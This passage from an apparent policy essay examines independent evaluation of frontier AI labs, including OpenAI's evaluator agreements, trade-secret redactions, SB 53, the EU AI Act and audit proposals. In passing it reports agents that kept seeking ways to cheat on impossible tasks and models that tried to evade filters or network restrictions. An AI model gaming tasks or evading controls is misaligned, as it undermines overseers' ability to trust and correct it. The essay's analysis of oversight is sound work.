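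Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators can investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Transluce, which has less reason to be hostile, also describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

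OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to work with outside experts in ways that used to be normal. According to Zvi, the stated reason for firing them was that they shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. The three have an obvious interest in how people see the dispute. But staff could become more careful about what they tell evaluators even if they disagree with the three, and evaluators cannot ask for records they don't know exist.

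Zvi welcomes the agreements as a first step and thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators. He also points out that none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety rules.

### Trade secrets that are also evidence of risk

An evaluator and a company can disagree in good faith about a redaction because the same fact may help a competitor and alert a researcher to a risk. The passage that OpenAI removed from the Hugging Face report is an example. Wijk and colleagues call the main model involved a "highly-persistent internal model". A rival that learned how OpenAI trained it might be able to build agents that keep working on a hard problem for days. A safety researcher might learn from the same account why so many agents with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat instead of giving up.

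Even a simple count can reveal both safety and commercial information. Suppose a report says that a model tried to get around its restrictions 50 times in a month. That is one attempt per 2,000 tasks if the model performed 100,000 tasks, but one per million if it performed 50 million. Readers need the number of tasks to know how worried to be, but a competitor could use it to work out how heavily the company relies on the model. The company can solve this by publishing the rate and keeping both counts private, as Anthropic did when it reported how often Claude Opus 5 tried to evade filters or network restrictions. But companies have no equally simple way to explain how a training method caused a problem without describing the method.

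A company that redacts such an explanation protects its lead, but outsiders can't find mistakes in what they can't read. The company also gets less credit when the news is good, since readers can't check why the evaluator was reassured. Other researchers still learn the conclusion, but they can't use it to look for the same cause in an open-weight model. Other developers may be using the same method without knowing that it is dangerous. The evaluator loses some authority too, because people can't see the evidence for its claim.

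Publishing the method also carries a risk, because it may help competitors build more capable models sooner, with the same fault or a different one. A detail about a model's training becomes less useful to rivals once they have better methods of their own, so a contract could let the company redact it for a year and require publication afterwards. The field would eventually learn the detail, although a year may be too long to wait if developers are using the method in the meantime.

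### What the law requires companies to tell officials

California, the European Union and the White House have each taken a different approach to what companies must disclose, and to whom.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as possible without defeating their purpose, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

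California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. It exempts these summaries from the state's public records law, so researchers cannot request them. The law defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company could therefore observe a good deal of deceptive behaviour and leave it out of its summaries because it does not consider the behaviour dangerous enough.

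Developers must separately report critical safety incidents to the same office, usually within 15 days. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report that combines information about these incidents without identifying the companies. The field will learn something about what goes wrong, but readers may not be able to connect a failure to the model or training method involved.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation on the model's design, training process, data, computing power and testing, and to provide it when the EU's AI Office or a national authority asks for it. Businesses that build products on the model receive a narrower set of information. The public gets a summary of the training data, which Anthropic and others now publish. Officials must protect trade secrets in everything else they receive.

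The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include the source code. These experts would not depend on the company for an invitation, which is one of the pressures on METR and Redwood. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it might not cover a model that a developer used only for its own research.

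President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The one-page, voluntary accord includes independent evaluation as one of its four measures. Reuters notes that the accord contains no instructions for carrying it out, so companies can choose their evaluators and negotiate terms with each. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord.

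| Arrangement | What officials or evaluators receive | What the field learns |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports of critical incidents | Safety frameworks, reports on released models and, from 2027, combined information about incidents |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation on request, and possibly access to the model | A summary of the training data |
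| White House Accord | Whatever a company agrees to show its evaluators | Whatever the evaluators may publish |

Confidential reports can still make the public safer, because an official who reads one can demand changes or warn another agency. They do much less for scientific understanding. A state emergency office is unlikely to rerun an experiment or notice that a company's explanation conflicts with a university's result. The Food and Drug Administration held the unpublished antidepressant trials for years, but the field learned how misleading the journals were only when outside researchers compared the published articles with the agency's reviews. SB 53 gives the state less information than those researchers had, because it receives only the company's own summary about internal models.

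### Proposals for stronger audits

According to Mother Jones, METR said in October that people running independent experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. This would include the training code and the simulations in which companies train and test their agents. With this access, evaluators could fully investigate a suspicion, which the Hugging Face investigators could not do when they heard that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate.

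Another option is to agree on minimum conditions for every review, so that evaluators do not have to bargain separately with each company. The AI Evaluator Forum has published such a standard, AEF-1, and Transluce will use it to describe the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, readers will see which companies allow more scrutiny. However, a voluntary standard cannot make a company accept an evaluator. Some critics of the Hugging Face review would prefer a law requiring companies to admit neutral investigators after a serious incident, as airlines must after a crash.

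Companies have argued that compulsory audits would be too burdensome. California's legislature removed a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 shortly before passing it. The Hugging Face investigation gives some idea of the expense. If reviewing each of the 80 incidents that California alleges took $400,000 of computing, the total would be $32 million. That is a lot for a start-up but modest compared with the hundreds of millions it costs to build a leading system. Skilled people may be harder to find than money, since few people outside the companies know enough to do this work. Every review also takes up the time of the company's own safety staff.

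The risk of leaks depends on what evaluators see. A stolen training method could help a competitor immediately, whereas a record of how a model behaved in a test usually would not. Supervised visits and company-owned devices reduce the risk. Banning evaluators from working for two companies at once would also reduce it, but would make them less useful. Someone who had studied agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic could say whether the two companies' models misbehave in the same way, which neither company can easily discover alone. The nuclear industry's INPO uses inspectors from rival companies, although it keeps their reports confidential.

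Evaluators may also grow too close to the companies they review. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI fired, was a founding member of Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI. Zvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Neither fact shows that anyone softened a finding. But an evaluator has a reason to avoid offending a company if its staff might want jobs there or its owners might want to sell to that company, even when the evaluator accepts no payment for the review. A public body could reduce this pressure by choosing the evaluators and paying them with fees from all developers, though it would still have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

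### Telling the public about internal models

Companies could also disclose more about internal models without letting outsiders in. A law could require a developer to announce when its staff start using a model more capable than any it has released, and to publish the results of its safety tests. California already receives summaries that it could publish after a delay, with trade secrets removed. Developers could regularly publish how often their monitoring catches different kinds of misbehaviour, measured the same way each time so that outsiders could see whether things were getting better or worse.

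Competitors would learn something about a company's progress from any of these. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, so an announcement that one company had pulled ahead might push the others to hurry. It might also attract thieves. But Anthropic's early publication of test results for Mythos suggests at least one developer has judged these risks acceptable.

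The wording of such a rule would matter a great deal. A law that required disclosure only when employees began to use a model in their jobs might not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face incident, which was a research model that OpenAI was running in a test.
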